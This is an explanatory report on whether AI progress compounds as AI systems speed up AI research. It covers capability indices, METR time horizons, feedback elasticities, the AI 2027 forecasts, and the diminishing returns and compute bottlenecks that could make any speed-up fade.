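# Compounding AI Progress and Possible Plateaus in Neural Network Architectures

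## How AI progress is measured and what it means for it to compound

AI progress compounds if improvements in AI make further improvements come faster. In the 1960s, the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", because it could design even better machines. Developers now use AI systems to build the next versions of those systems, and they do so increasingly, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that some observers see this as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see people using new tools in a fairly ordinary way. The kind of neural network in use today may also have a ceiling, in which case progress would slow as systems approached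 it.

This feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term that causes a lot of confusion. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that some writers use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people. In its broad sense, the term means AI helping to build better AI, regardless of how much the help matters.

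### Networks and how they learn

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Text goes in as lists of numbers. The network multiplies these by its weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this over many layers. Training sets the weights. Engineers choose the architecture beforehand: the number of layers, what each one computes, and which parts can pass information to which.

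Most large language models since 2017 use an architecture called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier positions to each position, giving more weight to the relevant ones. For example, it can add information about a noun to the position of a pronoun that refers to it. A small network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs again.

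A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it has the same number of consecutive steps available for each token, however hard the question. If it must give the product of two large numbers straight away, it has to do the whole multiplication in very few passes through the layers. Chain of thought gets around this by having the model write intermediate text before it answers. Each token it writes allows another pass, in which it can read its earlier partial results. Both theorems and experiments can help establish how far this lifts the limits of the architecture.

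Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the network processes huge amounts of text and adjusts its weights to predict the next token better. The remaining error is the pretraining loss, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes as a measure of how well the raw model can compress text. The second stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

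A reasoning model is a language model trained by RL to work through a long chain of thought. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024, as the first. They appeared amid doubts about the older approach, pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall" and companies turning to reasoning instead. Reasoning models changed how developers train and run a network but didn't require a new architecture, so people who say that "the old approach hit a limit" may mean either the training method or the architecture.

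### What goes into progress

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) diagrams the inputs and outputs of AI development. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and experiment compute is the computing power researchers use to test ideas. Research labour is the work of finding better methods, and data is the material a model learns from. Research labour and experiment compute produce better methods, which combine with training compute and data to produce a more capable model. That model can then do some of the research, creating a feedback loop. The paper treats the computing power needed to run the model during this research, called inference compute, as a further input.

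Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of capability, and it rises as methods improve. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁵ operations. A year later it uses 4 × 10²⁵ operations, with methods that need only a third as many for the same result. Training compute has grown fourfold, algorithmic efficiency threefold and effective compute twelvefold. With the old methods, an equally good model would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

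Cunningham and colleagues use the pretraining loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, as a real example. Better algorithms cut the training needed to reach that loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This narrow measure leaves out abilities that the loss doesn't capture, and the savings may well differ for much larger models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Developers compare AI models on standard tests called benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark is useful for one to three years, after which the best models score near the top and the test can no longer distinguish between them. Measuring a long-run trend therefore requires combining many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41, using models that took several of them to estimate how hard the benchmarks are relative to each other.

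The method comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives every model a capability $C$ and every benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$, and assumes that

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope controls how sharply scores rise with capability around that point. ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. Raising a model's ECI from 140 to 150 should raise its score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. A statistical procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once.

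Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in June 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, gets 150. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 150 isn't "15% more capable" than one at 130. The fit doesn't use release dates or compute, so if the best scores fall on a straight line over time, it isn't because the method assumed they would.

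A single number loses some information about a model's abilities. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. They also think their selection of tests leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

### The time horizon

METR measures AI agents by their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length here means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs each agent six times per task, then fits a curve relating the agent's chance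 of success to the human time. The time horizon is the point where that curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon has an about even chance of success on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance varies from task to task. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the problem, who are slower than someone who knows the project. The tasks are tidy and have success criteria that a program can check, unlike much real work.

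Time-horizon measurements are least reliable for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released as a revision in January 2026, uses 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Changing the mix of tasks can by itself shift results substantially, as when the revision raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, to 214 minutes. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

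### Why a straight line means exponential growth

A steady 14 points a year on the ECI sounds like linear progress. Underneath, it is exponential. To see this, Ho and colleagues took three families of Meta's Llama models, four models in each. Within a family the training recipe stays the same, so compute can be separated from better methods. They modelled capability as rising with the logarithm of training compute $F$:

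$$C = k \ln F + b = k \ln\left(F \times e^{b/k}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the return to more compute and $b$ is the quality of the methods. The quantity in the last bracket is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor. Adding a fixed amount $s$ to capability every year therefore requires multiplying effective compute by $e^{s/k}$ every year.

On the paper's scale, where GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, the best models gained about 0.55 a year. With the average $k$ of 0.168, that implies effective compute rose by a factor of $e^{0.55/0.168}$, or roughly 26, each year. Better methods contributed about sixfold by Ho and colleagues' central estimate, which leaves a little over fourfold for training compute. These figures are very uncertain because $k$ ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families, which puts the annual rise in effective compute anywhere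 from about 16-fold to 98-fold. The important point here is that equal gains in capability require multiplying effective compute by the same factor each time, whatever the exact value of $k$.

Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in line with their capability score (with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). A gain of 0.55 a year in the score corresponds to a horizon 7.6 times as long, or a doubling about every four months. Linear growth in the ECI therefore goes with roughly exponential growth in the time horizon.

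A real objection to reading too much into the straightness is that ten ECI points near the top needn't be the same gain in ability as ten points lower down. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI points to IQ points, whose spacing depends on modelling assumptions. I think it's sensible to say "acceleration" only when naming the scale.

### Four shapes of growth

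Public debate uses "exponential" and "accelerating" for several growth patterns that differ in their doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. In steady exponential growth, the doubling time is constant. If the growth rate rises once, the doubling time drops once and then stays constant, as when a horizon that doubled every seven months starts to double every four. Epoch AI dates a break of this kind in the ECI to April 2024. If the growth rate keeps rising, each doubling takes less time than the one before. An S-curve starts out like an exponential, but its doublings take longer and longer until growth nearly stops at a plateau.

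Three example curves start at a time horizon of 1 hour. In the first, the horizon doubles every 4 months, close to the pace METR measured for models since 2023. In the second, the first doubling also takes 4 months, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (4 months, 3.6, 3.24 and so on). The third is an S-curve that starts growing at almost the same pace and levels off at 100 hours.

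| Month | Constant doubling time | Doubling time shrinks by 10% | Levels off at 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 12 | 8 | 10.4 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 29 | 14 |
| 24 | 64 | 415 | 39 |
| 36 | 512 | 3.8 million | 84 |

The shrinking doubling times add up to 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the middle curve would reach infinity at month 40. No real quantity does that, so growth must fall below the curve before then, but the formula can't be used to predict when or why.

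For the first year the three are hard to tell apart. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in November 2025, was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. A proportional interval around 16 hours would run from 8.5 to about 36 hours, which includes all three values at month 16. A series of models pins down a trend better than one model can, but METR's tasks stop being reliable at 16 hours. METR gives a related reason for not fitting S-curves to its data, which is that small differences in the measurements lead to very different ceilings when only the early part of the curve is available.

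A one-time rise in the growth rate is also easy to mistake for ongoing acceleration. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four just before month 0 and then stayed there, future growth would match the column with the constant doubling time. Someone comparing this year with two years ago would correctly report an acceleration, but it would already have ended.

Even a growth rate that keeps rising wouldn't prove that AI is causing the acceleration, since companies might be buying chips faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define self-sustaining acceleration more strictly, as progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. This acceleration may not last, because the feedback that sustains it can weaken when some input runs short.

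### Three views of what comes next

One view is that AI progress will accelerate because better AI will speed up AI research more than the growing difficulty of discoveries slows it down, and doubling times will keep shrinking. A second view is that the speed-up will fade because harder problems and scarce compute will offset the help AI gives its developers. A third is that today's architectures will plateau because transformers, even with chain of thought, will reach a limit in reasoning that more compute and more of the same training cannot raise.

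## The case that AI progress speeds itself up

I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, a word that Cunningham and colleagues quote and reject. A better designer can still take longer to find the next improvement than its predecessor took to find the last, because the remaining improvements may be much harder to find.

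More recent versions of the argument focus on how strong the feedback is. They also drop Good's threshold, because an AI system can help by taking over parts of AI R&D one by one, without first having to beat people at everything. In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether this could lead to a "software intelligence explosion", in which better algorithms keep speeding up progress while the supply of chips stays fixed.

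### One trip round the loop

If researchers find a training method that needs 10% less compute for the same result, they can train a slightly more capable model on the same chips. That model helps with the next round of research, so the next saving comes sooner or is larger. Researchers then use that saving to train a model that helps even more.

Much of the help AI gives researchers is with ordinary work. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on METR's interviews at Anthropic, describes a researcher who used to need a day or two just to code some ideas and get them running. Now that AI does that part, the researcher tries more of them. Other researchers give an agent ten ideas at a time to build and test.

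*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the loop into three links. A higher ECI score has to lead to more AI research labour, which has to lead to more total research effort, which has to lead to a higher ECI score. Any of these links can be weak. A model could get better at mathematics competitions without getting much better at research. A laboratory could have ten times as many ideas but no chips to test them on, or it could test them all and find that the largest efficiency gains had already been made.

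### The feedback condition

Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of the whole loop as an inequality. Write $A$ for algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ for the amount it rises per month (call this the discovery rate) and $C$ for capability. Human labour and compute stay constant. Algorithmic efficiency then accelerates by itself if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

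Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity: the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%.

The first term is an elasticity that measures the direct effect of past ideas on new ones. Old discoveries raise it by serving as tools, but it falls because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. It is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues also cite studies of software and AI algorithms, including Eth and Davidson's, which find that past ideas alone don't meet the condition. The case for acceleration therefore depends on the second term.

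The second term, the loop through AI, multiplies two elasticities because the effects happen one after the other. If 1% more efficiency makes models 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises the discovery rate by 0.4%, then the discovery rate rises by 0.8% and the loop strength is 0.8.

Since a percentage change in an ECI score is meaningless, Cunningham and colleagues define $C$ as $e^{\text{ECI}}$, so that each extra ECI point multiplies $C$ by the same factor. Another definition would change both elasticities in opposite directions, leaving their product the same.

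The threshold is 1 because acceleration concerns the growth rate, $\dot{A}/A$. When efficiency doubles, the discovery rate must also double just to keep the growth rate where it was. This gives three regimes:

- If the sum is below 1, discoveries increase too slowly to keep up. Efficiency still rises, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If the sum is exactly 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. Cunningham and colleagues call this a knife-edge.
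- If the sum is above 1, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. This is self-sustaining acceleration.

### Two worked cases

If the elasticities stay constant and add up to $E$, the discovery rate is proportional to $A^E$. Each doubling of efficiency then takes $2^{1-E}$ times as long as the one before.

In the first case, the direct effect is 0.4 and the loop through AI adds 0.5, for a total of 0.9. Doubling efficiency multiplies the discovery rate by $2^{0.9}$, or 1.87. Because this is less than 2, the next doubling takes about 7% longer. In the second case, the loop adds 0.8, for a total of 1.2. The discovery rate rises 2.3-fold, and the next doubling takes about 13% less time. The table starts both cases with a doubling time of six months and adds the borderline case, where the total is exactly 1 and the doubling time stays constant.

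| | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 6.4 | 6 | 5.2 |
| Fifth doubling | 7.9 | 6 | 3.4 |
| Tenth doubling | 11.2 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Twentieth doubling | 22.4 | 6 | 0.4 |
| First ten together | 84 | 60 | 35 |
| First twenty together | 251 | 120 | 43 |
| All doublings together | no limit | no limit | 46 |

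AI makes a large difference even in the left-hand column. Without it, only the direct effect of 0.4 would remain, and each doubling would take about 52% longer than the last. Feedback from AI can therefore help substantially without being strong enough to accelerate progress by itself.

The slowdown in the left-hand column would also be hard to recognise while it was happening, because the first three doublings take 6, 6.4 and 6.9 months, which is close to steady exponential growth. Growth in staff and chips could easily turn this mild slowdown into a speed-up. In a rough calibration from September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that current feedback is below the threshold but getting stronger.

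In the right-hand column, infinitely many doublings fit into 46 months, after which training a capable model would take no computation. Practical limits would apply well before then, because the twentieth doubling would take only about 13 days, leaving very little time to train a large model and see whether the new method worked.

Individual improvements also have limits. Kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a network's arithmetic on a chip, can at most double in speed if they already use 50% of the chip's capacity. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve much more.

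A process that AI can't improve could limit overall efficiency gains. Suppose training needs two processes that each take half of the compute, and AI only helps with one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute for that one to zero, overall efficiency would only double. As AI approached that limit, the elasticities would fall and their sum would drop below 1. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration like this a "growth spurt".

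A spurt could still be very large. In the right-hand column, the first ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand in under three years, and the argument holds even if the acceleration lasts no longer than that. In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors list many bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out. They don't find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming, and they say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

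### What full automation would change

Good's argument requires a machine that can do all of the design work. The feedback condition depends instead on how much each further gain in capability adds to the rate of discovery. That amount could be large even while people still choose the research directions and AI only writes code and runs experiments.

Partial automation can speed up research only up to a limit. If people must do a tenth of the work themselves, and AI can't make them faster at it, research can go at most ten times as fast, however good AI gets at the rest. Research that starts out depending on people can therefore keep accelerating only if their share of the work keeps shrinking.

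Full automation does not guarantee acceleration either. If AI takes over all the research at a laboratory where the elasticities add up to 0.9, and they stay at 0.9, each doubling still takes 7% longer than the last. This is because the automated researchers face the same increasingly hard problems.

Full automation could still speed up progress dramatically. If the switch raised the discovery rate tenfold, every time in the left-hand column would shrink to a tenth, and the first ten doublings would take a little over eight months instead of seven years, though progress would be slowing throughout. Davidson argues more generally that automating AI R&D would make progress much faster even if it didn't then keep accelerating. Over a year or two, the size of the initial jump could easily matter more than whether the sum is above or below 1.

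### Revenue, compute and data

So far we have assumed that the amount of compute is fixed. In reality, more capable models earn more money, which companies spend on chips and data that make the next models more capable. The amount of compute therefore depends on earlier AI progress.

Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition to include this. They first rearrange the original inequality so that the loop through algorithms stands alone, and then add two economic loops:

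$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}} + \varepsilon_{Y,C}\,(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D}) + \frac{\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{Y,C}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}}\,(\varepsilon_{\dot{A},E}+\varepsilon_{\dot{A},K}) > 1$$

Here $Y$ is economic output, either the revenue of one company or the GDP of a country. $T$ is training compute, $D$ is data, $E$ is experiment compute and $K$ is the inference compute used for research. The second term covers revenue that pays for bigger training runs and more data, and the third covers revenue that pays for more research. The formula assumes that purchases of compute and data grow in proportion to $Y$.

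These loops can make feedback accelerate when it would fade with a fixed supply of chips. In the case that added up to 0.9, the first term is 0.5 / (1 − 0.4), or 0.83, which is below the 1 needed for acceleration. If capability is measured by effective compute, 1% more training compute means 1% more capability. If 1% more capability also brings in 0.2% more revenue, the total is 0.83 + 0.20 = 1.03, which is just enough for acceleration even before counting data or the third term.

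AI revenue growth appeared to accelerate in early 2026. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from combining the revenue of companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of the total increases, even if neither company's own growth rate does.

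Revenue is also an imperfect guide to how much compute AI companies can buy. The price of renting AI chips had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but Todd found that it had just risen by 30% in four months. At higher prices the same revenue buys less compute, though investors also have more reason to build data centres. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies largely fund their spending from investors, who act on what they expect AI to earn. This investment can far exceed current revenue, or stop while revenue is still growing.

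Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to run more slowly than the loop through algorithms, so most of the argument about an explosion within a year or two concerns software.

### From *AI 2027* to November 2026

The best-known forecast built on the software loop is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI at first helps it make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it could without AI. During 2027, the company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

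*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critical essay, describes how the forecasters calculated this. They estimated how long it would take to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help or more compute, and then how much AI would speed up that work. With a twelvefold speed-up, for example, a four-year step would take four months. They left out growth in compute because they expected everything to happen too fast for it to matter much. The dates therefore depend heavily on how much AI speeds up research at each stage. Amdahl's law is the rule that the parts of a job you can't speed up limit how fast the whole job can go.

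The group's forecast dates have since moved later, then earlier again. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a December update, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, in large part because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before full automation. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They revised that figure to about 75% in July.

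Most other forecasters had expected too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This counts against forecasters who expected less progress, but it provides little evidence about whether progress speeds itself up.

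The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier during 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates only slightly but introduced a new method. It took the multiple by which AI speeds up engineers, subtracted 1 to isolate AI's contribution, and extrapolated how quickly that number doubles. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029.

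That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human team in the world and no AI.

### The November forecasts

In early November METR's central estimate was that capabilities at Anthropic were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

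This surprised the forecasters, because three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November. Their model's reproduction of the *AI 2027* scenario reaches a speedup of 1.7 only around April 2027, according to 凤凰网. If METR is right, the actual speedup was behind the scenario and is now about five months ahead of it.

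The group then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several methods:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's reported level of R&D automation keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Each ECI point adds more uplift than the one before | July or December 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
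| The group's full model, limited to runs where AI has raised the pace 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first row assumes that the doubled pace holds, so a year brings about as much progress as two years used to. Research taste is skill at deciding what to try and how to read the results. If AI's research taste keeps improving as fast as it has recently, with no further speed-up, AI becomes superhuman at research in the second half of 2027. The two dates differ because only one of the calculations allows for uncertainty in its inputs.

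The last row adds compounding, meaning that the pace keeps rising as AI takes over more of the work. The median date moves five to seven months earlier, to February 2027. Compounding doesn't explain the whole shift, because the full model also usually starts from a higher level of research taste. In its median run, AI already matched a median human researcher in September 2026. When Lifland and colleagues required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later because research ability grew more slowly in those runs.

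Their overall judgement is less extreme than it was in February. They all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar date with a simpler argument. She works at METR but took no part in its investigation. She argues that more capable models speed up researchers more, and the researchers then build the next models sooner. If this acceleration compounds, she writes, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

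Cotra also explains that a doubled pace doesn't sustain itself, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. If human staff and compute keep growing at their old rates, AI's help has to keep increasing just to hold the new pace. So even the forecast in which the pace "merely holds" assumes that some feedback continues.

### How much follows from a faster pace

Davidson thinks many readers have conflated two conclusions: that AI will automate AI R&D sooner, and that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. He considers the new evidence for the first strong and the evidence for the second moderate.

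He reaches this view by checking each link of the loop. He now sees a much stronger link from a higher ECI to more research labour, because only about two years of ECI gains produced a large increase in labour. He is slightly more confident that extra labour raises total research effort, though compute could still cap the speed-up later. He also thinks research effort may be producing slightly more progress than expected. He still considers an explosion "far from inevitable" and is less bullish than the AI Futures Project.

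Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the dates should move closer, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. Small differences in how fast exponential progress accelerates can shift later milestones a lot, which is a good reason not to take the exact months in the table too seriously.

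Tadepalli (2026) raises a more fundamental objection in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR's evidence is about automating AI research, but AI that matches top experts at almost everything may require data from other fields, which faster AI research doesn't necessarily supply. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often do so for this reason, so evidence of faster AI research shouldn't change their minds much.

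In Cunningham and colleagues' model, algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while broader abilities and the economy did not, because only the narrow abilities that help find better algorithms need to feed back into research. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, starting with tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. It could still spread if the faster research produced something generally useful, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

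## The case that the speed-up will fade

Even if AI takes over most of the coding at a laboratory and doubles the pace of progress, the pace could still drift back towards its old level over the next few years. People who expect this mostly accept that AI already helps its developers, but they think that harder problems, scarce compute and the parts of the work AI can't improve will offset that help, and that some recent gains won't happen again.

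### Ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared how fast technologies improved with how much research went into them. Its best-known case is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The chip industry kept up this pace for decades, but each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

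The 2017 working paper of the same title estimates the effective number of chip researchers by dividing the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wages of highly skilled workers. That number rose 8-fold under the narrowest industry-wide measure of chip research spending and 26-fold under the broadest. In the central estimate, the improvement per researcher fell by 6.8% a year, which halves it about every ten years. The decline was steeper for corn. Research on seed yields rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, yet by the end yields were growing less than half as fast.

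The growth model of Charles Jones, one of the paper's four economists, describes this pattern. In the model, a technology's growth rate equals research effort multiplied by research productivity, which falls as the technology advances. A number called $\beta$ sets how quickly it falls. For chips $\beta$ is 0.2, so each 1% gain in density lowers research productivity by about 0.2%. For the US economy as a whole $\beta$ is 3.4. Chips therefore show unusually mild diminishing returns, and their research productivity fell as much as it did only because their density increased so much.

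Even mild diminishing returns can slow progress considerably over decades. If the chip industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, the model implies that it would have achieved about ten doublings by 2014 instead of 21, and that the tenth would have taken more than seven years.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, calls steady exponential growth an odd baseline. After 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds far more transistors than the first did and unsurprisingly takes more people. This is a fair complaint about the word "harder", but it matters less for AI, where even steady gains in capability scores require exponential growth in effective compute.

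In Jones's model, long-run growth depends on how quickly research effort grows, not on how large it is. A one-time boost from AI therefore wears off, as Cotra also argues. Suppose research effort grows 1.93-fold a year and $\beta$ is 0.6, which corresponds to the direct effect of 0.4 in the earlier worked cases. Algorithmic efficiency then triples every year. Suppose also that AI doubles research effort once, after which effort again grows 1.93-fold a year.

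| Time after the boost | Pace of progress, compared with no boost |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 2.0 times |
| 1 year | 1.35 |
| 2 years | 1.15 |
| 3 years | 1.07 |

The laboratory stays about a year ahead of where it would have been, but it no longer moves noticeably faster. If AI keeps improving and adding to research effort, whether the pace holds depends on the feedback condition.

Because progress keeps getting harder, the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of acceleration. In the podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) points out that a company where AI writes 90% or 95% of the code may need all that help just to maintain its old research speed.

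Duplicated work could weaken the boost further. In their main calculation, Bloom and colleagues assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas. They also try a version in which the flow rises with the 0.75 power of the number of researchers, so ten times as many researchers produce only 5.6 times as many ideas. In that version, chip research productivity falls more slowly, but the rate is still large at 5.1% a year. Copies of one AI model might duplicate each other's work even more than people do, because they all had the same training.

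### Experiments need compute

Suppose AI raises a laboratory's research labour tenfold while its experiment compute stays fixed. The gain in research depends on how well labour can substitute for compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour, a cost-minimising laboratory raises its ratio of labour to compute by about $\sigma$%.

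A standard formula gives research output $R$ from labour $L$ and experiment compute $E$. With equal weights on the two inputs,

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2} E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

If both inputs start at 1 and only labour grows, output rises by these factors:

| | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
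| Easy to substitute ($\sigma = 2$) | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |
| Cobb-Douglas ($\sigma = 1$) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| Hard to substitute ($\sigma = 0.5$) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 |
| Fixed proportions ($\sigma = 0$) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As $\sigma$ approaches 1, the formula becomes a Cobb-Douglas product, here the square root of labour times compute. Each tenfold increase in labour then multiplies research by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, however scarce compute has become. For this to hold, researchers must keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, such as running smaller experiments, stopping hopeless ones early, or working out on paper which ones to skip.

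An elasticity of 0.5 behaves like a project with two stages that can't overlap. Suppose each project takes a day of thinking and a day of computing. Ten times the labour cuts the thinking to a tenth of a day, so each project takes 1.1 days instead of 2, and the laboratory finishes 1.8 times as many. Even unlimited labour could at most double the number of projects, because each would still need a day of computing.

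With fixed proportions, every idea needs set amounts of labour and compute. The chips are already fully in use, so nine out of ten of the new ideas have to wait for compute.

Self-sustaining acceleration is unlikely in the bottom half of the table. Once labour is abundant, a better AI researcher adds almost nothing, and research can grow only about as fast as the supply of chips. In the top half, limited compute slows the feedback but does not stop it. Estimates differ on which half AI companies are in.

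One reason to expect the speed-up to fade is that small experiments can miss important discoveries. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) cites two methods that help only at large scale: the transformer and "mixture of experts", in which a network uses only some of its parts for each token. A million automated researchers limited to small experiments could test a method like these, see no benefit and drop it.

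Better algorithms let a laboratory repeat last year's experiments with less compute, so it can run more of them on the same chips. This doesn't help if a test is informative only when it uses, say, a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. Ten such tests use as much compute as the run itself, however good the algorithms are.

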